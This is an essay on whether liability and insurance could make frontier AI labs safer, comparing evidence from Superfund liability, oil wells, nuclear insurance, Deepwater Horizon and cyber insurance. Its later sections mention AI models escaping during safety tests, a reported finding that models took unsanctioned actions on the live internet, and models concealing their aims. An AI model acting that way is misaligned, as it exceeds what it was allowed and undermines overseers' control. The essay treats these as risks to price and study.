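Better evidence about large companies comes from a court ruling that reduced what they had to pay. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US government can make polluters clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country held its parent company liable if the parent had controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for instance to commit fraud.

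In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ended the broader approach. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent has since been liable only if a court can set aside that legal separation or if the parent itself ran the polluting operations.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in the regions where they already had it. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Because many parents owned plants in both kinds of region, Akey and Appel could compare plants within the same company.

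Releases of toxic chemicals into the ground rose by 5–9% at the newly protected plants. They didn't change at plants without a parent company, so a regional trend is an unlikely explanation. The protected plants' output and employment hardly changed, but the plants became 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that cut pollution. So these companies took less care without growing. For that reason, this study separates care from the other responses better than any other in the group. In *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the paper, Sussman (2019) calls its execution careful.

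The effect also appeared at plants with publicly traded parents, which are usually larger companies. Emissions at these plants rose by about 17%. Financial health seems to have mattered more than size. The increase was about three times as large for parents closer to financial distress as for healthier ones, and it came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. It was also larger where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as it does when they hold stock options. Akey and Appel advise caution with these comparisons because the groups also differed in other ways.

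A later study provides similar evidence. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

The Bestfoods result is evidence against the view that large companies would be just as careful without the threat of paying. Public companies have reputations to protect, yet their plants polluted more once the parent was less likely to be held liable. But most of the pollution control continued. The subsidiaries were still liable and other environmental laws still applied, so we can't tell from the study how careful the companies would have been with no liability at all.

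### Handing the danger to someone else

Companies can also respond to higher liability by moving dangerous work to a company that could never pay for the harm. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied workplace hazards that cause disease long after exposure. By the time workers fall ill, a small company that exposed them may have little money or no longer exist. Using US data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries. The evidence is indirect, since small companies can enter an industry for many reasons besides taking over a large company's dangerous tasks.

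Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite in the oil industry. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill led to heavier liability, oil companies contracted out less of their work. Brooks argues that a contractor with few assets takes less care and so causes more accidents. If the oil company still bears part of the cost of those accidents, hiring the contractor can cost it more than it saves.

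It is harder to say whether heavier liability made tankers safer. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limit on a shipowner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. For a 100,000-ton tanker, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. But the same law phased in double hulls and improved the response to spills, so a later fall in spills wouldn't show how much liability had contributed. The new limit was also well below the worst losses. A single large spill in a sensitive area can do billions of dollars of damage (Jin and Kite-Powell, 1999).

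More recent evidence from oil and gas wells fits Ringleb and Wiggins better. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The sale may not fully explain this, because wells that are expensive to plug may also be more likely to change hands.

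Regulators may even be less likely to enforce the law against a financially weak company than against a strong one. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes officials who don't enforce clean-up laws against owners of wells and mines because enforcement could bankrupt the owner and leave taxpayers to pay for the clean-up. A government that considered a lab vital to the economy might likewise hesitate to shut it down for failing to insure.

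Labs are unlikely to hand the training of their best models to a shell company, because those models are what they sell. Safety testing is easier to contract out. When an outside partner misconfigured the network for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic had to investigate and tell the victims. If labs expect to answer for their contractors' mistakes in this way, then by Brooks's argument, they have a reason to keep dangerous tests in-house or choose contractors carefully.

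### Which findings apply to the largest labs

Large Texas producers didn't respond to the bond requirement, which suggests that insurance would add little when a company can already pay for the harm it might cause. A lab worth $1.5 trillion could pay for something like the $50 billion accident, but if it faced a $5 trillion disaster, it would be more like a small producer that can't afford to plug its wells.

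However, the remedy that worked on small companies isn't available for such a disaster. Michigan's tank owners had $1 million of cover against leaks that cost an average of $125,000 to clean up. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.4% of a $5 trillion loss, and none of these studies tested a requirement nearly that small relative to the harm.

Recent rules for oil and gas wells put the heaviest burden on financially weak companies. In 2026, New Mexico set bonds of $150,000 per well for the wells at highest risk of abandonment, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Utah made a similar change, and both states reserve cheaper bonds that cover many wells for operators unlikely to abandon them. An insurance mandate only for the largest AI labs would instead target the developers that can pay most. It would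 be justified only if their models could do far more damage than anyone else's.

All these hazards also caused harm often enough for researchers to count the cases. Suppose each of five AI labs has a 0.10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and an insurance mandate halves it. The mandate would prevent an average of one disaster every 400 years, so a study like the one in Michigan could never detect the benefit. Researchers would have to study smaller incidents, such as models escaping during tests, and assume that whatever prevents those also prevents disasters.

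The Bestfoods study is the most relevant to large labs, because it shows a change in care at companies with plenty of assets. Its results suggest that shielding a lab from liability would make it somewhat less careful, and that the effect would be greater at a lab in financial trouble. Applying the 5–9% figure to AI would be a mistake, though, because a lab that delays a model can lose its lead, whereas a chemical company can dump less waste by spending some money.

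The ruling itself matters less for labs with rich backers than it might appear. Akey and Appel count a company as a parent only if it holds at least half the voting shares. Alphabet is such a parent to Google DeepMind, and could in theory keep dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. But Google sells the resulting models itself, so victims could probably sue it directly.

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, without holding a majority of the votes. Like other shareholders, they can lose their investment but don't normally owe the lab's victims anything, so a ruling like Bestfoods would take almost no liability away from them. A law that made them liable would put far more money at stake than a $20 billion policy. But minority investors have less say than a parent company over a lab's daily precautions, so they might not be able to make the lab more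 careful.

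## Case histories: nuclear power, Deepwater Horizon and cyber insurance

Disasters are too rare to produce statistics like those on fuel tanks and oil wells, so most of the evidence about catastrophe insurance comes from the histories of single industries. Supporters of AI insurance usually point to nuclear power, while sceptics point to cyber insurance. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill comes up less often, although BP looked more like a leading AI lab than most nuclear operators do, because it was rich and carried most of its own risks.

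### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by capping what anyone could owe the public for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers pooled their money to cover the first $60 million, and the government promised to cover the rest. As the industry grew, its contributions replaced the government's promise, which no longer applied to large reactors after 1982.

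The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The commission, or NRC, licenses and inspects American reactors.)

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy for each site | $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies |
| Charge after an accident | About $15 billion ($158 million for each of 95 reactors) | All reactor owners, equally per reactor |
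| Surcharge of 5% if that runs out | About $750 million | All reactor owners, equally per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Not fixed | Congress decides whether to provide more |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as the industry insuring itself. Owners pay no real premium for it in advance and owe money only if an accident somewhere uses up the first layer.

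This arrangement is designed to compensate victims and does very little to make an operator pay for its own carelessness. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the NRC, puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion. If an American reactor did that much damage to the public, a company that owned only that reactor would owe about $166 million, less than 0.1% of the total, and a company that owned a single reactor elsewhere in the country would owe the same amount despite having no part in the accident.

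The first layer does have a risk-priced premium. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges for poor results. The surcharges correlate with the regulator's own reports, so the inspections seem to measure something real. But a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, and an owner can't change either once the plant is running.

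The premiums are also small, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the premium equals little more than one day's sales. The insurers also set aside about three-quarters of each premium for claims and, ten years later, refund what they haven't needed. These refunds depend on claims across the industry, so an operator can't earn a larger one by being more careful than everyone else.

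### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania already had liability insurance on 28 March 1979, when about half of one reactor's core melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

The insurance worked well for people living nearby. The insurers had $140 million available and were already offering help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Over the next 24 years the insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for legal and other expenses.

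But it had not prevented the accident, and neither had the company's much larger interest in keeping its reactor intact. Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost $973 million, about 23 times the $42 million the insurers paid in claims. Three Mile Island is therefore a counterexample to the simplest version of the first position, that a company with a great deal to lose will take enough care.

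The operators might have coped better if they had heard about a similar accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also misunderstood what was happening before they regained control. The regulator and the liability pool, which covered reactors across the country, were both in a good position to pass on such warnings, but neither made sure that this one reached Pennsylvania.

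Premiums rose only modestly after the accident. Trout's explanation is that the insurers had already priced the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, whereas the government had estimated one per 20,000. Later experience supported the insurers, although the study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so hindsight may have affected its estimate. If the insurers did know the risk that well, an insurer can price a danger correctly for a whole industry and still fail to get the operators to reduce it.

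### What changed after the accident

The owners of other plants saw that a second accident could end the industry, whoever caused it. Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them, and shares lessons among operators. In 1980 they started a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

INPO and NEIL both depend on a federal rule. After the accident, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own plant, so it began requiring owners to insure against that expense. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only NEIL sells the cover. NEIL insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL policy and break the NRC's rule.

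INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also go over managers' heads. In the late 1980s, the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, frustrated INPO by not heeding its warnings. The NRC had shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO took its warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. Trout cites this as proof of INPO's power. It also shows how much that power depends on the regulator, because the board was dealing with a plant that the government wouldn't let it run.

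Peer pressure sometimes discouraged openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge in court. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Companies that share a reputation have good reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep embarrassing facts from the public.

### How much credit insurance deserves

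Critical safety incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, while each plant produces more electricity. Trout writes that this happened "in no small part thanks to insurers," but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. At the same time, operators learned from experience, and many found that a well-maintained reactor also breaks down less. Under the same assumptions as before, a reactor loses about $860,000 in sales for each day of an unplanned shutdown, so fixing a fault early often pays for itself. This differs from AI, where a lab that adds a month of testing usually gives up revenue.

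The order of events also suggests that insurers don't deserve most of the credit. The industry set up INPO before NEIL existed, because it feared another accident and harsher regulation. American Nuclear Insurers had been in business throughout, so having an insurer can't by itself explain why safety improved when it did.

Trout grants that sceptics "have a point" about Three Mile Island, but says nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without insurance. He also reads the history as evidence that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors. This evidence is suggestive at best, because NEIL arrived together with INPO and the new rules. NEIL is also hard to compare with American Nuclear Insurers, because it mainly insures the owners' own property, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public.

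Joint liability alone seems to have done little to make nuclear operators police each other. In 1975 Congress added a second layer to Price-Anderson that made every operator responsible for part of the damage from any other operator's accident, but the operators didn't start policing each other until four years later. Trout thinks this is because they paid nothing in advance. The small size of the liability may have been just as important, since in 1979 an operator could owe only $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, which hardly justified a system of inspections.

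Insurance probably helped most by making INPO hard to leave. The government could have achieved much of this by requiring every operator to belong to INPO. But NEIL's members also pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a financial reason to want honest inspections that a membership rule alone would not have provided. This plausibly contributed to the improvement, beyond what the operators' fear and the regulator would have achieved by themselves.

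### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days.

BP was worth about $180 billion before the accident and had made a $16.6 billion profit the previous year. By 2018, it put the total cost at about $65 billion. This included more than $14 billion for the clean-up and other emergency work, $4 billion to settle criminal charges, and $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and five states. Much of the rest went to businesses and individuals. BP's shares lost about half their value within ten weeks, but the company survived. It paid these costs, suspending its dividend and selling assets to raise the money.

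Hardly any of the money came from insurers. Most companies pay for small losses themselves and insure against large ones. BP had decided in the early 1990s to do the opposite, as Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith described in *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (1993). It reasoned that insurers were good at handling routine claims, but had less money than BP to cover very large, unusual losses and knew less about the risks. This is close to the reason Flo and Rudolf gave for ruling out frontier labs as customers. By 2010, BP's main cover came from Jupiter Insurance, a captive insurer that BP owned, so any payout would be BP's own money. Jupiter would pay at most $700 million for one accident, which was about 1% of the eventual cost.

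BP might legally have owed much less. The Oil Pollution Act made companies pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill from an offshore well, but it capped their liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million. The cap didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and BP waived it soon after the spill. The law also required companies to prove that they could pay for a spill, but only up to $150 million.

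The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon accident listed nine decisions that increased the risk, and found that most of them saved time. For example, BP's engineers sent home a team that had come to the rig to test the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours, on a rig that cost roughly $1 million a day to run. The crew then misread a pressure test that should have warned them the seal had failed. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault.

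BP had an enormous financial incentive to run the cement test. The test and the delay would have cost about $630,000. With $65 billion at stake, they would have been worth the money if they reduced the chance of a disaster by 1 in 100,000. But nobody on the rig was thinking in those terms. The engineers were weeks behind schedule and could see the cost of each further day, whereas they had never experienced a blowout on this scale.

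In Shavell's model, a company that can pay for all the harm it causes takes the right amount of care. BP could pay, so the Deepwater Horizon accident is strong evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee careful decisions throughout a company. The way BP was run must be part of the explanation. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people five years earlier, and BP had promised to improve.

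An insurer might not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Transocean had insurance, including $560 million of cover for the rig, and its crew still misread the pressure test along with BP's men. The judge assigned Transocean 30% of the fault. A $1 billion policy would have covered about 1.5% of BP's eventual cost, so even a large discount on the premium would have been very small compared with what BP already stood to lose.

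An insurer's engineer with the authority to stop work until someone had tested the cement might well have made a difference. A government inspector could have had the same authority, but the agency responsible for offshore safety also collected the government's oil and gas revenue, and the commission found its oversight badly lacking. The commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute, modeled on INPO.

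We can't infer from Deepwater Horizon how often rich companies fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a company stops drilling in time. In 2006 Exxon, which was even larger than BP, abandoned a very deep well in the Gulf called Blackbeard after spending nearly $200 million on it, because it feared a blowout. Exxon had its own reasons to be careful after the Exxon Valdez spill. Boomhower's findings in Texas suggest that a smaller company might have behaved worse than BP at the same well.

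Deepwater Horizon also wasn't a clean test of full liability, since the $75 million cap could have led BP to expect a smaller bill. The cap had too many exceptions for a sensible company to rely on, but we can't rule out that it, or the prospect of government help, had some effect. The companies relied on public emergency services during the spill, though Trout found on a quick look that they ended up getting little for free.

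### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. The victims could then sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. Insurers later extended the policies to other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment.

Governments had high hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to make the market grow. Schwarcz and Wolff recount the reasoning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and would charge lower premiums to customers who adopted them. They could also update their requirements every year, while a new regulation might take many years to pass.

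This mostly didn't happen, partly because insurers lacked data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. Attackers also changed their methods as soon as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers didn't foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

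Insurers also found it hard to tell secure customers from insecure ones. Most relied on long questionnaires about topics like encryption and software updates. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts, any one of which could let an attacker in.

A proper technical inspection would have found more, but competition discouraged it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light, and that insurers feared losing business to rivals who asked for less. Low premiums help explain this. Trout gives a typical price for cyber cover as 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $10 million policy would cost $50,000 a year at the top of that range. An insurer that spent $20,000 on an inspection would use up 40% of that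 premium, and a customer found to be secure could take the result to a cheaper insurer the next year.

Even an accurate price might not have improved security much. A 20% discount on that policy is worth $10,000, far less than the salary of one security engineer, and a large company already has much better reasons to avoid a serious attack.

Insurers could have learned from claims which precautions work, but the lawyers kept findings out of written reports, which sometimes left insurers with no record of the safeguards that had been in place. In 2022, twenty years after California's law, Congress ordered operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress would have acted much sooner if it hadn't waited for insurers to solve the problem.

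### The replies to Schwarcz and Wolff

Trout answers that this account is becoming outdated. Insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, and they work with cloud companies that can already see much of what an insurer needs to know. Insurers have also largely agreed on some precautions to require of every customer, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

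Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* goes further and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. They insisted on it because they couldn't measure the risk. That precedent is encouraging for AI, where risk is even harder to measure, but technology companies and regulators were promoting multi-factor authentication too. It is also an unusually easy case because it is cheap, well understood and useful to almost everyone, and there is no equivalent yet for preventing a model from concealing its aims.

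CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check whether customers' safeguards exist. This is hard to reconcile with Trout's description of continuous scanning. Both may be partly right, since a scan can find an exposed server more easily than it can establish how a company's staff behave.

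Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. He attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, when staff suddenly worked from home on poorly protected systems. But profits are evidence that insurers charge enough overall, not that their customers became more secure. Trout himself says that profits reveal little about how well insurers price individual companies' risks. Insurers also protected their profits by limiting or excluding coverage for the largest losses.

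His best argument for crude pricing is that it can still discourage risky activity. If premiums rise with a company's size or the scale on which it uses a technology, growing costs more, even if the insurer ignores how careful the company is. This could be useful for AI labs, which may be moving too fast as well as too carelessly. But the effect would be small unless the premium was large compared with the profits from growth, and crude pricing would slow the most careful lab as much as the least careful one.

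The two sides agree more about the conditions under which insurers reduce harm. In Trout's review of the research, insurers make more effort when they have a few large customers than many small ones. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also do better when they specialise, when the law makes it clear who must pay, and when one loss could seriously hurt them, so that they can't simply wait for claims and adjust their prices later.

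Insurers do worse against criminals, because securing one company can send attackers to another, and a company insured against ransom demands may be a more attractive target. On almost all of these points, cyber insurance was a bad candidate for improving safety and nuclear insurance was a good one. Trout's explanation of the difference is convincing, although he developed it after both outcomes were known.

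### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear power | Deepwater Horizon | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Mostly large | One of the world's largest | All sizes |
| Number of insured firms | Few, with 58 reactor sites in 2019 | BP mostly covered itself | Very many |
| Frequency of loss | One major accident since 1957 | Very rare on this scale | Frequent attacks, a few of them huge |
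| Type of insurer | One liability pool and one mutual | BP's own captive | Many competing insurers |
| Role of the state | Compulsory cover and a powerful regulator | Little compulsory cover and a weak regulator | Few reporting rules until recently |

There are so few leading labs that an insurer could send engineers to inspect each one, as insurers do in nuclear power. This would avoid one of the main obstacles in cyber insurance, where a thorough inspection costs too much compared with the premium. Inspecting even a single lab would be worthwhile if the policy were large.

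Rare losses don't seem to make insurers ineffective. Cyber insurers learned surprisingly little from plenty of claims. Nuclear insurers handled claims for only 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, so they had to rely on inspections and engineering judgment. But because accidents are so rare, it is difficult to know whether those inspections prevented any.

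The effect of the type of insurer is hard to separate from the effect of the state. Nuclear power had a specialised pool, a mutual, compulsory cover and a regulator that could close a plant, while the cyber market had none of these for most of its history. The comparison therefore can't tell us whether a mutual for AI labs would work without a strong regulator. Nuclear power already had the pool, compulsory cover and a regulator when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and these weren't enough until the accident frightened operators into cooperating.

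BP is the closest match to a leading lab in size and in its attitude to insurance. A team at a lab could likewise skip a test because it is behind schedule, even if the lab has every financial reason to prevent an accident. An insurer would help such a lab mainly if it could require the test, because the premium would be tiny compared with the losses the lab already faces.

Labs are more like the customers of cyber insurers than like nuclear plants in how quickly their technology changes. A nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same equipment, so its inspectors can get to know it. A lab may replace both its best model and the methods for containing it within months, so what an inspector learns could soon be obsolete.

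## What insurers can cover and how they would price it

An insurer can inspect a lab or insist on a test only if it has sold the lab a policy. The largest labs have some insurance, but hardly any of it would pay for a catastrophe.

### What a large lab can buy now

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI against new AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that accounts of the amount differ. If the figure is right, the cover was at most 0.1% of the $300 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI that spring. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich as saying that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

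OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that the company might draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. According to CSIS, both labs have also looked at captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Neither arrangement would change a lab's incentives much, because the lab's own money would still be at risk.

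Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes adds that the company expects a severe incident to bring regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust as well as damages. A liability policy would normally pay only the damages, so even a well-insured lab would still have some reason to be careful.

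Anthropic's insurers didn't pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact considers it unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic is paying itself. Even the whole sum would be about 1% of the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September 2026. Although a copyright claim isn't an accident, the settlement supports the view that a rich lab can manage losses of this size without an insurer.

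Contracts probably protect labs from their customers' claims more than insurance does. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under such terms, a hospital that paid $2 million in fees over that period and lost $50 million because of a faulty model could recover only $2 million. Labs make an exception when a customer is sued for copyright infringement, and promise to pay those claims. The limit doesn't bind outsiders, who never signed the contract.

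### What the policies leave out

Most current business policies don't mention AI. Trout lists several common kinds that might pay if someone sued an AI developer, including general liability cover for injuries and damaged property. Courts usually read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, and brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses so far.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this accidental cover. Standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI. The Information found in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's clause applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the lawsuit. AIG, however,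 has an exclusion ready but says it has no current plans to apply it.

These new exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI, because a large lab can pay for a moderate accident itself.

The important exclusions for catastrophes are much older. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a foreign military used a lab's model to shut down a power grid, an insurer could refuse to pay under both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

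Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. In one of Trout's examples, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits against a company whose policy has a limit of $5 million per claim. The insurer pays $5 million in total, because the lawsuits have the same cause and so count as one claim. A faulty model that harmed thousands of people could also count as one claim.

Disputes over what an exclusion means can take years to resolve. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, insurers disputed a claim of roughly $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an excluded act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

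### How much the market could pay

Trout bases the $20 billion limit for one company on other industries. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. A more recent estimate from S&P Global suggests that the limit is about right or slightly high. S&P expects that insurers won't be able to fully cover the largest data centre projects, because the property at a single site is now worth $20 billion to $30 billion. The practical limit for AI liability is probably lower, because an insurer can value a building far more easily than it can predict what a model might do. OpenAI's reported cover was 1.5% of Trout's limit.

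The insurance industry as a whole has much more money. US property and casualty insurers had combined capital of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, the year of the data Trout uses. This capital also backs their policies on homes, cars and everything else. Trout roughly estimates that they have sold $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total, or about 27 to 41 times their capital. They can do this because house fires and car crashes in different parts of the country rarely happen all at once.

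| Loss | Share a $300 million policy would pay | Share $20 billion of cover would pay | Loss compared with US insurers' capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | 3% | 100% | 0.9% |
| $50 billion accident | 0.6% | 40% | 4.5% |
| $5 trillion cyberattack | 0.006% | 0.4% | 4.5 times |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic in the US) | 0.002% | 0.1% | 14.5 times |

Insurers around the world could add to this capital, but after a global disaster they would also have their own claims to pay. No private market could pay for a $5 trillion loss. Insurers could pay for a $50 billion accident if they spread the loss widely enough, but they have shown no sign of wanting to.

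AI losses might also occur together, because a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of its business users on the same day. Kalinich says insurers can't afford one mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". A lab's insurer would probably also insure many of the victims, and would have to pay for their damaged property and lost business on top of the lab's liability. This added exposure is a good reason to keep the lab's policy small, but it also gives a large insurer a stronger motive to prevent the disaster than the lab's policy alone would.

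### Pricing an event that has never happened

An insurer starts from the expected payout, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by what the policy would pay. For house fires, insurers can estimate that chance from past claims. For rare disasters, they can learn very little from a clean record. Suppose five labs each operate for four years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 10% per lab per year, there would still be a 12% chance that none of them had one. So the clean record can't rule out a risk a hundred times as high as the 0.10% in the earlier worked example.

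Instead, insurers can use a scenario model, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Suppose a lab's models escape during testing five times a year. One escape in 100 reaches a critical system outside the lab, and in one in 50 of those cases nobody stops the model before it does at least $20 billion of damage. The chance of such a disaster is then

5 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.10% a year

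and the expected payout on a $20 billion policy is $20 million a year.

Insurers can use incidents and near misses to estimate the number of escapes. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for tests like these is probably between 4% and 15%, which is precise enough to be useful.

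The chance that an escape becomes a disaster is much harder to estimate. No AI system has ever done $20 billion of damage, so the insurer has to ask experts. If some of them put that chance at 1 in 500 and others at 1 in 5, the expected payout could be from $2 million to $200 million.

CyberCube, a company that models risks for insurers, has sorted possible AI losses into six families of events. When insurers choose scenarios, a list like this makes them less likely to overlook a type of disaster. But it doesn't show how likely each type is, and it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

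Better incident records would also help insurers set prices. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year, partly because NASA removes identifying details and reporting gives them some protection from punishment. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Insurers could learn from anonymous reports how often models escape across the industry, but they would need each lab's own record to charge safer labs less.

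Even good data would go out of date quickly. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. An insurer that priced a policy on the 2018 figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

### Carpenter's proposal

As part of the federal programme that backs terrorism insurance, the US Treasury already collects data from insurers and has them estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the Treasury run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

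Asking every insurer about the same scenario would be cheap, and no lab would have to buy a policy first. The Treasury could add up the answers and see where losses would accumulate. An insurer might discover that it covers a lab, two hospitals and a power company that would all file claims after a single cyberattack.

However, such an estimate assumes that the disaster happens, so in Shavell's model it would help to measure the harm, H, but not the chance of a disaster or how much a particular precaution reduces that chance. Insurers would also be estimating their own losses rather than society's. An insurer that had excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully answer that a $5 trillion attack would cost it nothing. The Treasury would have to ask separately about uninsured losses, which may make up most of the damage.

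Labs wouldn't pay anything in the exercise, so it would add no direct incentive for them to be careful. It might still help legislators decide how much cover to require or how large a tax to impose, and it would give insurers practice before anyone asked them to write a policy.

### Does a lab know its own risk better than an insurer?

Flo and Rudolf are right that labs know far more than insurers. A lab sees its own training runs, failed tests and internal incidents, and it decides which of them outsiders hear about. Anthropic has allowed only vetted organisations to use its Mythos model because the model is so good at finding software flaws. Gallagher Re concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because of such restrictions and because public tests have become too easy for the best models.

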